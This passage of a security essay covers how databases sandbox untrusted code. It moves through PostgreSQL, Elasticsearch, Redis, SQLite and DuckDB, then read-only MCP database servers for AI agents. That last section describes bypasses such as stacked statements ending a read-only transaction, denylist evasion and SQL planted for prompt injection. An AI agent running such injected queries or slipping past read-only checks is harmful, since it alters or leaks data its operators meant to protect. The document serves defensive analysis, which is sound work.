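The untrusted version, PL/PerlU, offers all of Perl, which a company might want for a function that sends mail. PostgreSQL's *Trusted and Untrusted PL/Perl* explains that only superusers, the accounts with full control of the database, may create functions in an untrusted language. The file-writing function would work if a superuser created it in PL/PerlU. PostgreSQL also runs the two versions in separate Perl interpreters so that privileged operations can't leak from PL/PerlU into PL/Perl.

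This rule limits who can write a PL/PerlU function, but ordinary users may still be able to call it. If the mail function let its caller choose a file to attach, a user could make it send a file that only the server's account can read. The function would then be a confused deputy, and PostgreSQL relies on the function's author to prevent this.

PL/Python was once available only as a trusted language. An early edition of PostgreSQL's *PL/Python* says the language ran functions in Python's restricted mode, blocked the call that opens files, and allowed imports only from a list. These restrictions relied on rexec, which Python's developers abandoned in 2003. In *Expect problems with PL/Python and Python version 2.2.3+ & 2.3+*, PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane asked whether anyone was offering a substitute and wrote that without one, PL/Python would have to become an untrusted language.

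Lane wanted to rename the language plpythonu, partly to make the change in behaviour more obvious. In *PlPython*, elein (2003) suggested letting both names work for one release, so that people had time to reload their existing functions. But functions written for the restricted language could then have run without restrictions under the language's old name. PostgreSQL 7.4, released that November, used only the new name.

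The release note said that a version for ordinary users might follow if Python regained a restricted mode. Twenty years later, a reply in the mailing-list thread *When will trusted PL/Python be supported?* (2023) quoted the note and added, "The situation has not changed." The current edition of PostgreSQL's *PL/Python* still lists only the untrusted form. PostgreSQL's developers could not confine Python, so they restricted who may write it. This is safe but excludes most people who might want to use it.

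### Elasticsearch and the Groovy sandbox

Elasticsearch, a search server written in Java, accepts scripts in requests. A film site might send one that moves popular films up the search results. The original default scripting language, MVEL, had no sandbox. Elastic acknowledges in *Scripting and Security* that a script sent this way could read files, run commands and access Elasticsearch's internals. Attackers were already taking over machines through Elasticsearch servers open to the internet.

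From version 1.2, Elasticsearch refused scripts in requests by default. Administrators could still save scripts as files on the server for users to call by name. This was much safer, but users could no longer write a new script whenever they needed one.

Elasticsearch 1.3.0 again allowed scripts in requests, for languages with a sandbox. Elastic recommended Groovy, another general-purpose language that runs on Java's runtime, and told users they could now send Groovy scripts "safely". In February 2015 Elastic disclosed CVE-2015-1427, which let Groovy scripts escape the sandbox and run shell commands as the user running the server. It affected versions 1.3.0 to 1.3.7 and 1.4.0 to 1.4.2. Version 1.3.0 had introduced the Groovy sandbox, so the sandbox had been vulnerable from the start.

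Elastic turned the Groovy sandbox off by default in versions 1.3.8 and 1.4.3 rather than try to repair it, which meant that Elasticsearch rejected Groovy scripts in requests. After talking to Groovy's developers, the company had concluded that the language was "too dynamic to be properly contained by a sandbox". A Groovy program can decide while running which classes and methods to use, much as a Python program can follow links from one object to another.

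Servers stayed unpatched for a long time. GCVE's *CVE-2015-1427* (2015) shows that in March 2022, seven years after the fix, the US government added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, though the entry doesn't date the attacks.

Lucene Expressions, which works on numeric fields and has no loops, was the only language Elasticsearch still accepted in requests by default. It could adjust a film's score but was far too limited for many of the tasks users had scripted in Groovy.

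### How Painless resolves a method call

Elastic decided to write its own language, Painless, which became the default in Elasticsearch 5.0. Jack Conradson, the developer who took on the job, argues in *Painless* that a language people can run remotely is very hard to secure unless its designers plan for that from the beginning. He had at first thought writing a new language was crazy, given how many already existed.

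Painless resembles Groovy and compiles to the same bytecode as Java, but a script can use only the classes, methods and fields on an allowlist. According to Elastic's *Painless scripting language*, using anything else causes a compilation error, and the allowlist varies with the kind of task the script performs. The allowlist omits, for example, Java's method for finding a class by name, which untrusted code could use to look for classes that open files or start programs.

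Elastic's *Understanding method dispatching in Painless* explains that Painless chooses which method to run by the object's type, the method's name and the number of arguments. If a script calls a method of a list and passes two arguments, Painless looks for a permitted list method with that name that takes two arguments. It ignores the arguments' types. Java also considers their declared types, and Groovy considers their types when the script runs.

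As a result, Painless can't offer two methods that differ only in the types they accept. For example, Java's class for text-pattern matches has two methods called `group`, one that takes a number and one that takes a name. Painless keeps the first and renames the second `namedGroup`. Similar changes occur throughout the language, so code copied from Java often needs editing.

Elastic justifies the design as fast, consistent and easy to maintain, and it probably helps security too. Each combination of type, name and argument count identifies at most one method, so a script can't use an unusual argument to make a permitted name call a method that nobody reviewed. n8n's JavaScript checks failed partly because a value could look harmless when checked and then turn into a forbidden name.

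Elastic has to maintain a compiler and a long allowlist for Painless, and users have to learn a language they can't use anywhere else. A mistake in the allowlist could still expose a dangerous method, so Elastic adds other layers. In the 8.x releases, Elastic's *Scripting and security* named Java's Security Manager as the next layer, before entitlements replaced it. The server also uses an operating system restriction that prevents it from starting other processes. This restriction would block shell commands like those in CVE-2015-1427, but it would not stop an escaped script from reading the server's files.

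Painless also has to protect availability. *A New Elasticsearch Scripting Language* (Everett, 2017) mentions counters that monitor loops. Administrators can also restrict one especially resource-intensive kind of script to a fixed list.

Elastic's *Scripting and security in Painless* goes too far when it says that the language "ensures that you won't get compromised when using it". An allowlist controls what a script can use, but it doesn't protect against bugs in the compiler or in the Java runtime that runs the compiled code. Redis has repeatedly had bugs at that level.

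### Redis: Lua with libraries removed

Redis keeps its data in memory and runs users' scripts in Lua, a small language that developers often embed in larger programs. Lua's core does little beyond calculating and handling data. Libraries provide access to the machine, and the host program controls which ones are loaded. Redis leaves out the library that calls the operating system and the one that loads further modules. A script therefore starts without any reference to those functions, much like a WebAssembly module without imports.

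This arrangement depends on how Redis is built. The Linux distribution Debian supplied Lua as a separate shared library instead of using the copy that comes with Redis. Reginaldo Silva, who found the resulting flaw, describes it in *An unexpected Redis sandbox escape affecting only Debian, Ubuntu, and other derivatives*. Debian's version set up some global variables that Redis's own copy of Lua doesn't have. The packagers cleared two of them but missed a third, which gave access to the module-loading library that Redis had deliberately left out.

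The flaw, CVE-2022-0543, let anyone who could run a Lua script run any code on the host. Debian's *CVE-2022-0543* calls it a packaging issue specific to Debian. Ubuntu bases its packages on Debian's, and its releases 20.04 and 21.10 were also vulnerable, though 18.04 was not. Ubuntu's *CVE-2022-0543* (2022) dates the flaw to 18 February 2022 and scores its severity 10 out of 10. It was on the US list of exploited vulnerabilities by 28 March, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-0543* (2022).

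Redis's developers could not have found this flaw by reviewing their own code, because it came from Debian's packaging. Debian's clean-up worked as a denylist, removing only the names its packagers had thought of. A test that compared everything a script could reach with a list of expected names would have caught the extra variable, no matter who built the program.

### A memory error 13 years old

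CVE-2025-49844 was a flaw in the Lua interpreter itself. Lua has a garbage collector, which frees the memory of objects that a program no longer needs. If the collector frees an object that the interpreter is still using, an error called a use-after-free, other data may take its place, and the interpreter will treat that data as the original object. An attacker who controls the new data may be able to corrupt memory and make the process run machine code of their choice.

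Lakhani (2025) announced the flaw on behalf of Redis in *Security Advisory* on 3 October 2025. A specially written script could cause the garbage collector to make this mistake. The script didn't need any of the missing libraries, because running any Lua program involves managing memory. Every release with Lua scripting was vulnerable. *RediShell*, by Wiz, the security company whose researchers found the flaw, estimates that it had been in the code for about 13 years. The researchers had reported it in May at a hacking contest in Berlin.

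Redis fixed its open-source editions in versions 8.2.2, 8.0.4, 7.4.6 and 7.2.11. For one series of its commercial product, Lakhani's advisory twice named the wrong fixed build, so some customers who had promptly upgraded to 7.22.2-12 or 7.22.2-14 had to upgrade again, to 7.22.2-20.

Redis advertised a severity score of 10, but Schaumann (2025), in *redis*, pointed out that the assumptions published with the score give 9.9. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Redis Lua Use-After-Free Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) gives 9.8. The practical disagreement is that Redis says an attacker has to log in and Zero Day Initiative says otherwise. Both can be right, because the official Redis container doesn't require a password by default. Wiz counted about 330,000 Redis servers exposed to the internet, about 60,000 of them without authentication. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest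 in the problem looking large, but even a much smaller number would be worrying. Redis had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could use Redis's access rules to block the commands that run scripts. This worked because it kept untrusted code out of the interpreter; no setting could make the interpreter safe while scripts still ran in it.

Redis has had other bugs like this. Redis' *Security Advisory* for CVE-2024-46981 describes an earlier use-after-free in almost the same words, again involving the garbage collector and every version with Lua, but rates its severity at only 7.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-23631* records another use-after-free in May 2026 that depended on how Redis servers copy data to one another.

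More will probably follow, because AI models have made such errors much easier to find. Valkey, which split from Redis in 2024 and shares much of its code, published five security advisories in its first 21 months and seven in the first eight months of 2026. *Keeping up with AI* (Olson, Murphy and Patro, 2026) reports that three researchers independently found the same use-after-free in Valkey's script debugger within two weeks. Few people use the debugger, but any attacker who can reach it can exploit the bug.

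### What a small language buys

A small language has far fewer escape routes for its designers to check than Groovy or Python. With Lua or Painless, the host starts with very little and adds what scripts need, so someone can realistically review everything it has added. Lucene Expressions goes further by leaving out loops, so a script can't loop forever.

But the language's rules hold only if the engine enforces them correctly. When it doesn't, an empty environment gives little protection, as an attack on LuaRocks, a website that distributes Lua packages, shows. Each package comes with a description file that is itself a Lua program. LuaRocks' *Security Incident September 2026* (2026) explains that the site ran these files with no access to global functions and a cap on the number of instructions, which are stricter limits than Redis imposes. But the loader accepted precompiled bytecode as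 well as source text, and the engine didn't verify bytecode before running it. A hostile file could therefore access the server's memory directly and find the functions the sandbox had hidden. Attackers did this several times in July and August 2026. LuaRocks fixed the flaw by accepting only source text, and replaced every credential the server had held.

An error lasted for 13 years in Lua's interpreter, even though it is far smaller than V8 and a smaller engine should contain fewer errors.

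What an attacker gains from such an error depends on what else the server's process can reach. Wiz recommends running Redis under an account without administrator rights and limiting its network access, which makes it harder for an attacker to reach other machines. These measures can't protect the database's own records, so customers who must not see each other's data need separate server processes, each able to open only one customer's files.

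## SQLite and DuckDB: limiting what a query may touch and consume

PostgreSQL and Redis are separate servers that an operator can run under an account with few privileges. SQLite and DuckDB are embedded databases, libraries that run inside the host program's process. A query therefore runs with the host's ambient authority, and if it crashes the engine, it also crashes the host.

The two projects give almost opposite advice about hostile SQL. SQLite's *Defense Against The Dark Arts* calls any malfunction SQL can cause, such as a crash or corrupted memory, "a serious bug" that the developers will promptly fix. It lists precautions for running untrusted SQL but presents them as an extra layer of defense that SQLite does not strictly need. DuckDB tells developers to treat SQL "like code in Bash or Python" and to run untrusted queries only inside a sandbox, such as a container, a virtual machine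 or the WebAssembly version of DuckDB.

The advice differs partly because the engines do different work. People use DuckDB to analyse data wherever it is stored, so a query can read files, contact web servers and load extensions. SQLite mainly works on database files that the host has opened, although a query can attach others.

SQLite's promise is also narrower than it sounds, because it covers only errors in the engine. The engine is working correctly when it executes a statement that deletes every customer record or a query that runs all night. SQLite's developers acknowledge that valid SQL can use unlimited processor time, memory and disk access. They also class SQL injection as a way of running an attacker's code, which is similar to DuckDB's comparison with Bash. Their main examples of programs that run strangers' SQL are Chrome and Safari, which both put the feature that did this,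 WebSQL, inside a sandbox.

### The authorizer, and how Fossil uses it

SQLite's engine hook is the authorizer, a function the host supplies. SQLite calls it while compiling a statement into a program for its internal virtual machine. According to SQLite's documentation, the function receives a number for the kind of action and up to four strings, such as the names of a table and a column.

The two ways of refusing are "deny", which rejects the whole statement, and "ignore", which gives the query NULL in place of a forbidden column. Any answer SQLite doesn't recognise causes an error, which is a fail-safe default. If the host answers "ignore" to a deletion, SQLite still deletes the rows, but one at a time instead of clearing the table at once. A host that wants to prevent deletions therefore has to answer "deny".

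Hipp (2017), who created SQLite, explains that the authorizer was made for web applications. The first was a bug tracker called CVSTrac. Fossil, a system that stores a project's source code and bug reports, copied the design. A Fossil site can let anonymous visitors write SQL queries about its bug reports without letting them read users' passwords.

Hipp (2007), in *report.c*, implements this with an allowlist of 13 tables, plus any table whose name starts with a particular prefix.

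| A visitor's query tries to | Result |
|---|---|
| List the open bugs | Runs, because the table of bug reports is on the list |
| Read the table of users | Fails, because that table is not on the list |
| Read a column marked private | Runs, but the column is empty unless the visitor may see addresses |
| Change or delete a bug report | Fails, because the hook allows only reading |
| Attach another database file | Fails for the same reason |

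Fossil also checks that the text contains a single statement and uses SQLite to determine whether the compiled statement is read-only. The text check would be weak protection by itself, but the hook doesn't depend on it.

The hook allows every SQL function, which is reasonable only if no function available to a query can do harm. A host that added its own function for reading files, for example, would also need to check function names.

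An authorizer protects only the statements that SQLite compiles while it is installed. Fossil installs it before compiling a visitor's query and removes it afterwards, so every other place that runs SQL from a doubtful source needs its own protection. One such place was the SQL that sets up the bug-report tables. drh (2020), in *Check-in [fb41384045]*, added an authorizer there in August 2020, as part of a group of security fixes. (drh is Hipp's username.)

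The host must also keep the authorizer in place while a statement runs, because SQLite may have to recompile the statement if the database's structure changes. The engine's developers can also forget to call the authorizer. The draft notes for version 3.54.0 list new calls for functions in a column's default value, which the authorizer had not covered (SQLite, 2026).

The list itself needs upkeep. In April 2021, drh (2021), in *Check-in [cfb6e5eae3]*, restored access to a group of tables that an earlier change had blocked by mistake. Just over an hour later, another change hid the private columns in those tables from users without the right permission. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for allowlists applies only to the first mistake. People notice when a legitimate report stops working, but a column that is too easy to read produces no error message.

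### Hostile database files and the command-line safe mode

SQLite's documentation recommends turning on the defensive flag before running untrusted SQL. The flag stops ordinary SQL statements from deliberately corrupting the database file. SQLite should withstand hostile SQL even when the file is corrupted, but the flag keeps an attacker who can supply only SQL from creating a corrupted file to exploit.

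An attack can also come from the database file, which can contain views and triggers, pieces of stored SQL that run when someone reads or changes a table. If a host has added a function that sends email and then opens a stranger's file, a harmless query from the host could trigger a stored call to that function, making the host a confused deputy. SQLite lets the host mark the file's stored SQL as untrusted, restrict a function to direct calls, or disable views and triggers. For especially risky files, its documentation recommends running an integrity check before any other statement, though this takes time.

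A flag in SQLite's command-line program has also failed. It turns on a safe mode for running untrusted scripts, which should block functions that affect the machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2022-46908* (2022) records that from version 3.37.0 until the fix in 3.40.1, safe mode still allowed some of the prohibited functions, including one that writes files. The entry rates the flaw 7.3 out of 10, or high severity. SQLite's developers call it "not serious" and question whether it is a security issue at all, since it affected only people who used the command-line program in safe mode. This is true, but those people were relying on safe mode to contain the script.

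The developers also dismiss most catalogued flaws in SQLite. They argue that nearly all of them require an attacker who can already run SQL, and that such an attacker can tie up the machine with a valid query and so gains nothing more by crashing it. This argument is good for an ordinary application but weaker for a host that deliberately runs untrusted SQL under time and memory limits, because a crash can take the host down despite those limits.

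Some of the flaws are memory errors, such as CVE-2025-6965, which let SQL make the engine read past the end of an array. The developers advise hosts that run untrusted SQL to install the latest fixes. There have been many fixes recently, and the July release notes for version 3.53.4 describe the problems it fixes as "mostly coming from AIs" (SQLite, 2026).

### DuckDB's settings, and which ones a query can reverse

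DuckDB's main security flag, `enable_external_access`, is on by default. Turning it off stops queries from opening outside files or loading more extensions. DuckDB's security settings include no equivalent of Fossil's table-by-table rules.

An operator who wants queries to read some files can name them in `allowed_paths`, or name whole directories in `allowed_directories`. According to DuckDB's list of settings, queries can access these files and directories even when external access is off. Naming them restricts nothing while external access is on, so the operator must also turn it off. Arc's developers did both when they replaced their list of forbidden SQL patterns. Corgea's *Arc has an authenticated arbitrary local-file read via DuckDB I/O functions* adds that Arc reads back the external-access setting to confirm that it is off, and that extensions DuckDB has already loaded keep working.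 The operator should therefore decide which extensions to load before locking DuckDB down.

The allowed directories apply to the whole DuckDB instance. If two customers' files are in the same allowed directory, this setting can't stop one customer's query from accessing the other's files.

Once the operator has turned off external access or community-written extensions in DuckDB, no query can turn them back on until the database restarts. Most security settings work this way, but the caps on memory, threads and temporary storage don't, so a hostile query could raise its own memory limit. To prevent this, as the last step the operator turns on `lock_configuration`, which freezes every setting except any listed in `allowed_configs`.

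DuckDB can also store credentials for cloud services, which it calls secrets. By default, it hides the keys when a query lists the secrets, which stops an attacker from copying a key and using it elsewhere. But queries can still use the stored credentials. If a credential can write to a company's cloud storage, so can any query. Untrusted queries should therefore run in an instance that holds only the secrets they are allowed to use.

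### The function that ignored the flag

CVE-2024-41672 is a 2024 DuckDB flaw that let `sniff_csv`, a function that inspects data files, return their contents even with external access disabled. OSV's *sniff_csv provides filesystem access even when enable_external_access is disabled in duckdb* (2025) explains that a security researcher found the flaw while testing a system. The ordinary function for reading a data file correctly failed with a permission error. Locking the configuration did not stop `sniff_csv`, because it did not check the `enable_external_access` setting.

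The flaw affected version 1.0.0, and DuckDB fixed it in 1.1.0. Until then, operators could protect themselves with a different setting, which disables the local file system altogether. This worked because the setting acted on the layer that every function uses to open files. This is complete mediation, and it protects new functions automatically. The error messages suggest that, for external access, each file-reading function did its own checking, so a developer could forget to add the check to one of them. DuckDB's manual now shows an error about "file system operations" when external access is off, which suggests that the developers have moved this check to the lower layer too.

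A similar mistake appeared in August 2026, this time in an extension. NVD's *CVE-2026-58139 Detail* (2026) describes a function in DuckDB's AWS extension that could reveal keys in full, even if the operator had told DuckDB to hide them. Any user who could run SQL could call it. OSV's *DuckDB AWS Extension Security Policy Bypass via load_aws_credentials Procedure* (2026) records a fix. Each extension can add functions whose developers have to know about every relevant flag, which is a good reason to load as few extensions as possible.

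### Limits on the size of a query

The controls described so far restrict what a query can reach. SQLite also limits the size and complexity of queries. The default limits are very high, and SQLite's documentation suggests much lower ones for hosts that run untrusted SQL.

| What SQLite limits | Default | High-security value |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a text or binary value, in bytes | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
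| Length of a SQL statement, in bytes | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Columns in a table or result | 2,000 | 100 |
| Depth of an expression | 1,000 | 10 |
| Queries combined into one | 500 | 3 |
| Instructions in the compiled program | 250,000,000 | 25,000 |
| Arguments to a function | 127 | 8 |
| Attached databases | 10 | 0 |
| Length of a text-search pattern, in bytes | 50,000 | 50 |
| Depth of triggers that set off other triggers | 1,000 | 10 |

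The default limit on function arguments in SQLite's table is out of date and is now 1,000. The high-security values are only suggestions, but SQLite's developers expect that most applications could lower their limits greatly without losing anything they need. An expression depth of 10 might be too low for the long, nested queries that reporting tools generate, so developers should test their own queries first.

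Setting the limit on attached databases to zero stops a query from opening a second database file. The other limits mostly keep queries from wasting resources, but they can also block attacks on undiscovered bugs. In early 2025 SQLite's developers fixed a memory error in a function that joins pieces of text. An attacker could trigger it only with a very long separator, over 2 megabytes according to one SQLite page and hundreds of megabytes according to the release notes. Both lengths exceed the high-security limit of 1 megabyte for a single value, and the release notes confirm that systems following the advice on limits were not vulnerable.

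### Why a short program can run forever

SQLite's instruction limit caps the number of instructions in the compiled program. It doesn't limit running time, because a program with a loop can execute the same instructions any number of times. SQLite's manual once noted that the engine didn't enforce the limit. According to the change history from SQLite (2017), enforcement began in March of that year.

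Suppose a customer sends a recursive query that starts with the number 1 and makes each new row by adding 1 to the last, with no stopping condition. SQL allows recursive queries, and they have many legitimate uses, such as following a chain of managers up to the head of a company. SQLite might compile the customer's query into 40 instructions, far below the limit of 25,000, but the query would never finish because 15 of those instructions repeat for every row and there is always another row.

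The host can stop it with a progress handler. SQLite's *Query Progress Callbacks* describes this as a function that SQLite calls after roughly every N instructions it executes. If the function returns anything but zero, SQLite interrupts the query. Say the host sets N to 100,000 and the machine executes 50 million instructions a second:

1. SQLite calls the handler about every two milliseconds, and the handler adds one to a counter.
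2. After 1,000 calls, the query has run for two seconds. Its 40-instruction program has executed 100 million instructions and produced more than six million rows.
3. The handler returns 1, and SQLite stops the query with an error.

The handler could check a clock instead of counting. Counting allows every query the same amount of work, however busy the machine is, while a clock limits how long other users wait. A host can do both in the same function.

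A time limit would still be necessary if the authorizer banned recursive queries. A query that joins a table of 10,000 rows to itself twice may have to check a trillion combinations. At five instructions per combination, the machine in the example would need more than a day. Fossil allows recursive queries and caps the compiled program at 10,000 instructions, which limits how complicated a query can be but not how long it can run.

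The progress handler has gaps too. It runs only between instructions, so if an instruction calls a host function that waits for a slow web server, the handler can't interrupt the query until the function returns. Stinner's time limit for pysandbox failed for a similar reason. Before version 3.41.0, SQLite also didn't call the handler directly while planning a complex query, so planning could run past the time limit. Each connection also holds only one handler, so if a developer later adds one to update a progress bar, it silently replaces the one that enforces the time limit.

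DuckDB's list of settings includes no time limit for queries. According to its documentation, developers should enforce strict timeouts in the application, as Willison did from Python when he tested DuckDB's restrictions in January 2026.

### Memory, processors and disk space

SQLite has a soft and a hard limit on memory. The soft limit is advisory, according to SQLite's *Impose A Limit On Heap Size*. SQLite caches less data as it nears this limit, but will exceed it rather than let a query fail. Requests for memory beyond the hard limit fail. SQLite's documentation suggests choosing a value by measuring the highest memory use under typical queries and adding a margin.

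Both limits apply to all of a process's SQLite connections combined. If a host serves ten customers from one process, one customer's query can use up the whole allowance and make the others' queries fail. The limits count only the memory that SQLite itself requests. A host that collects ten million result rows in its own list can still run out of memory, so it should cap the number of rows it accepts. SQLite doesn't enforce either limit in some configurations, so the operator should test them with a query that needs more memory than they allow.

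A very short query can use a lot of memory. For example, SQLite has a text-formatting function that can pad a word with spaces to an enormous width. Developers can cap the width when they build SQLite, but SQLite uses the same function to record table definitions, so a cap shorter than the longest definition can stop legitimate tables from working.

The host can limit the disk space a SQLite database uses by capping its number of pages. With pages of 4,096 bytes, a limit of 25,000 pages comes to about 100 megabytes. The host sets this limit with a SQL command, so its authorizer should stop untrusted queries from issuing the same command. The limit doesn't cover the temporary files that SQLite writes during a large sort, which need a separate disk quota.

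DuckDB's limits are simpler to set, but by default one instance can use nearly the whole machine. The table shows what the defaults allow on a machine with 16 processor cores, 64 gigabytes of memory and 500 gigabytes of free disk space.

| DuckDB's cap | Default | On this machine | What it leaves uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | One per core | 16 | How long the query keeps them busy |
| Memory | 80% of the total | 51 GB | Data that the query moves to disk |
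| Temporary storage | 90% of free space | 450 GB | The database itself, and any files the query exports |

These defaults suit an analyst working alone. On a shared server, two DuckDB processes could each try to use 80% of the memory. Lowering only the memory cap may shift the load to temporary storage, where DuckDB writes intermediate results when memory runs short. The examples in DuckDB's documentation limit an instance to 4 threads, 4 gigabytes of memory and 4 gigabytes of temporary storage. None of the listed settings limits how much data a query may fetch over the network, so an operator who leaves external access on has to control that from outside DuckDB.

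The engine itself enforces all these limits. If a bug leaves a query stuck where the engine no longer checks whether to stop, the only certain remedy is to kill the process. With an embedded database, that also kills the host, unless the host runs the engine in a separate process. This is a practical reason to follow DuckDB's advice even when using SQLite. The operating system can then cap the separate process's memory and processor time, and the host can kill it and start another without interrupting other users.

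## Read-only database tools for AI agents

An agent that needs a company's data usually gets it through an MCP server connected to the company's main database. *Access MySQL over MCP with vsql-mcp* (Levin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate process holds a database credential and turns the agent's tool calls into queries. Typical tools list the tables, describe their columns and run a query. The agent doesn't need to see the credential, but its queries run with all the rights of the credential's account.

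Many of these servers are advertised as read-only. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) gives the example of an agent that answers questions about customers' transactions. The agent has no reason to change a record, and the operator wants to be sure that neither a mistake nor a prompt injection can make it do so. Read-only access is meant to prevent such changes, but it doesn't keep the records secret.

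The Model Context Protocol doesn't specify how to keep that promise. Akamai, an internet security company that reviewed about 300 official MCP servers, notes that the protocol leaves each developer to decide how a server stores credentials and what database permissions it has. Developers therefore built their own read-only modes, and several made the same few mistakes.

### Anthropic's reference server

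In November 2024 Anthropic released a small MCP server for PostgreSQL as a reference implementation. For each query, the server did four things:

1. It took an open database connection from a shared pool.
2. It told PostgreSQL to begin a read-only transaction.
3. It sent PostgreSQL the text of the agent's query.
4. It rolled back the transaction and returned the connection to the pool.

A transaction is a group of statements that a database treats as a unit. It ends with a commit, which keeps any changes, or a rollback, which discards them. According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, when a transaction is read-only, the database engine itself blocks commands that create, alter or delete tables, or that change rows in any table that isn't temporary.

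The mistake was in step 3. The server's PostgreSQL library accepted several statements in one string. One statement could end the transaction, and PostgreSQL would then run the rest with the account's full rights. Datadog's researchers deleted every table in a test database this way. When the server tried to roll back, PostgreSQL only issued a warning that no transaction was in progress.

The engine enforced the read-only transaction correctly, but untrusted code could switch it off, just as it could a DuckDB flag that the operator had forgotten to lock.

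Datadog calls the flaw SQL injection, which may seem odd for a tool designed to run any SQL it receives. The flaw was that a submitted command could close the transaction the server had wrapped around it.

Datadog's patch sends the query as a prepared statement, which can contain only one SQL statement, so the query can no longer end the transaction and then run another command. The patched server also closes the connection after each call instead of returning it to the pool.

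A security researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a report and a patch on 1 April 2025. On 9 April it also sent the patch to Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, and Zed released a fix the same day. Anthropic fixed its source code on 29 May and archived the server that day, along with others it considered unready for production.

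The fix never reached the people who had installed Anthropic's package. When Datadog published its findings on 21 August 2025, the latest release still had the flaw, and people and automated systems were downloading it about 21,000 times a week. An undated course page from VIPS, a college, recommends the same package and tells readers that it cannot write to the database "by design". The page's sample configuration logs in with an account called "readonly". If that account can only read, its permissions provide the protection that the page credits to the server.

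### Settings left behind in a shared connection

Datadog recommends giving the server a database account with few permissions, whether or not the operator installs the patch. An account without permission to delete tables can't delete them, even outside a read-only transaction. But limited permissions didn't prevent another attack that Datadog demonstrated, which left a harmful setting in a connection that other people would use.

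Opening a database connection takes time, so many programs keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. Each connection has a session with its own settings, including a time limit for statements. Any PostgreSQL account can change that limit for its own session.

Suppose an attacker's query ends the read-only transaction and then sets the time limit to one millisecond. The server returns the connection to the pool with the new limit still set. Another user then asks the agent for last month's sales and gets the same connection, and PostgreSQL cancels the query after a millisecond. The limit stays in place until the connection has been idle for ten seconds, when the pool closes it by default. A busy service may never leave it idle that long.

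PostgreSQL's permissions can't prevent this, because the attacker and the colleague use the same account and the same session. The attacker had to end the transaction, because PostgreSQL reverses a change to a setting when the transaction containing it rolls back. The patch blocks that step and also discards the session after every call, so nothing can carry over to the next user. Each query then needs a new connection, but the added delay is probably acceptable when a model takes several seconds to write the query.

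Leftover settings can also expose one customer's data to another. Some services record the current customer in a database setting, which PostgreSQL uses to show only that customer's rows. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, warns that the next customer to use a shared connection may inherit the setting, and recommends a form of it that expires with the transaction. This prevents accidental leaks, but untrusted SQL might still be able to change the setting, so a separate database account for each customer is safer.

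### Servers that check the query first

Other MCP servers examine each query and reject it if it might change something. The simplest check looks only at the first word. A server from ExecuteAutomation accepted any text that began with SELECT, the SQL command for retrieving data. OSV's *GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw* (2025) explains that the text could contain further statements, as in Anthropic's server, and that even a single SELECT can call functions that change data or end other users' sessions.

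Akamai found the same check in a server for Apache Pinot, an analytics database. The server also accepted network requests without a login, so anyone who could reach it could run queries. Its maintainers added a login option in October 2025, which lowered the risk but left the weak check in place. A server for another database, Apache Doris, took the name of the database to query as an argument and added it to the front of the SQL without checking it. The server's validator then examined only the first part of the result. Apache fixed this flaw in December 2025.

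**Denylists.** AWS Labs, which publishes open-source tools for Amazon's cloud services, offers an MCP server for PostgreSQL that is read-only by default. The server checks each query against a denylist of words and functions, such as commands that change data or settings. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) reported that this list was incomplete and that a query could modify data despite the read-only mode. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, an analysis by a software company, the list blocked a command for changing settings but not a function that did the same thing. Putting a function's name in quotation marks could also hide it from the check.

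Five days later, AWS disclosed a more serious flaw in the same server, *CVE-2026-87911* (2026). The server's read-only mode allowed a form of PostgreSQL's COPY command that starts a program on the database's host. This allowed a complete escape from the database, but only if the operator ran PostgreSQL themselves and had given the MCP server an account allowed to start programs. An account with ordinary read permissions would have prevented the escape.

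In both cases the attacker didn't need a login and could instead place SQL in material that an authorised user's agent would process, which makes prompt injection a likely route. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws. HOL's vulnerability tracker (HOL, 2026) dates that version to 25 June, about ten weeks before the first bulletin, so operators who updated promptly already had the fix when AWS announced the problem. As of its source check on 5 December, the tracker did not list the first flaw as exploited.

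AWS Labs' server for MySQL, another widely used database, had a similar weakness. AWS's *CVE-2026-85788* (2026) explains that comments inside a query could get a forbidden statement past the check. The check and the database engine interpreted the same text differently.

ProxySQL is a program that sits between applications and their databases. Its read-only tool for agents rejected text containing any phrase on a denylist and required the first word to be on an allowlist of commands. If the text passed, the tool sent all of it over a connection that accepted several statements at once. In *CVE-2026-48774*, Sawicki describes a test in which a harmless first statement passed the check and a second one renamed a table.

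The tool reported only the result of the harmless statement, so an agent or a person reading its reply would not have known that anything had changed. Sawicki found the renamed table by checking the database directly. The tool had also returned the connection to its pool with results still unread, which made the next query fail. One request had again affected the next through a shared connection, this time as a side effect.

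Sources disagree about which versions of ProxySQL are vulnerable. Sawicki lists 4.0.6 to 4.0.8, with a fix in 4.0.9, while the description in OSV's *CVE-2026-48774* (2026) lists 3.0.0 to 3.0.8, with a fix in 3.0.9. OSV's machine-readable data includes releases from the 3.0, 3.1 and 4.0 series, so the developers probably published the same code in all three. An operator running a release from any of these series should check for the fix.

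**Syntax trees.** Crystal DBA's Postgres MCP Pro had a more careful design. In its restricted mode, it parses a query into a tree and checks the parts, including function names, against an allowlist. But VulnCheck's *Postgres MCP Pro 0.3.0 Restricted-Mode Bypass via FROM-Clause Function* reports that it didn't check function names in the FROM clause. SQL lets a function there supply rows as if it were a table, and the parser represents this use with a different kind of branch, which the allowlist permitted regardless of the function inside it.

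A query could therefore call a function that reads files on the database server. The tool also used a read-only transaction, which didn't prevent this because reading a file changes nothing. VulnCheck rates the severity at 9.2 out of 10. PostgreSQL normally lets only highly privileged accounts use these file functions, so the danger depends on which account the operator chose. OSV's *CVE-2026-85620* (2026) lists every version up to 0.3.0 as vulnerable, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85620* still showed no fixed version in early December.

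n8n's legacy engine had the same kind of gap. Its checks covered forbidden names where an expression read a property but missed them where they appeared as ordinary variables. An allowlist of names protects only the places where the code consults it.

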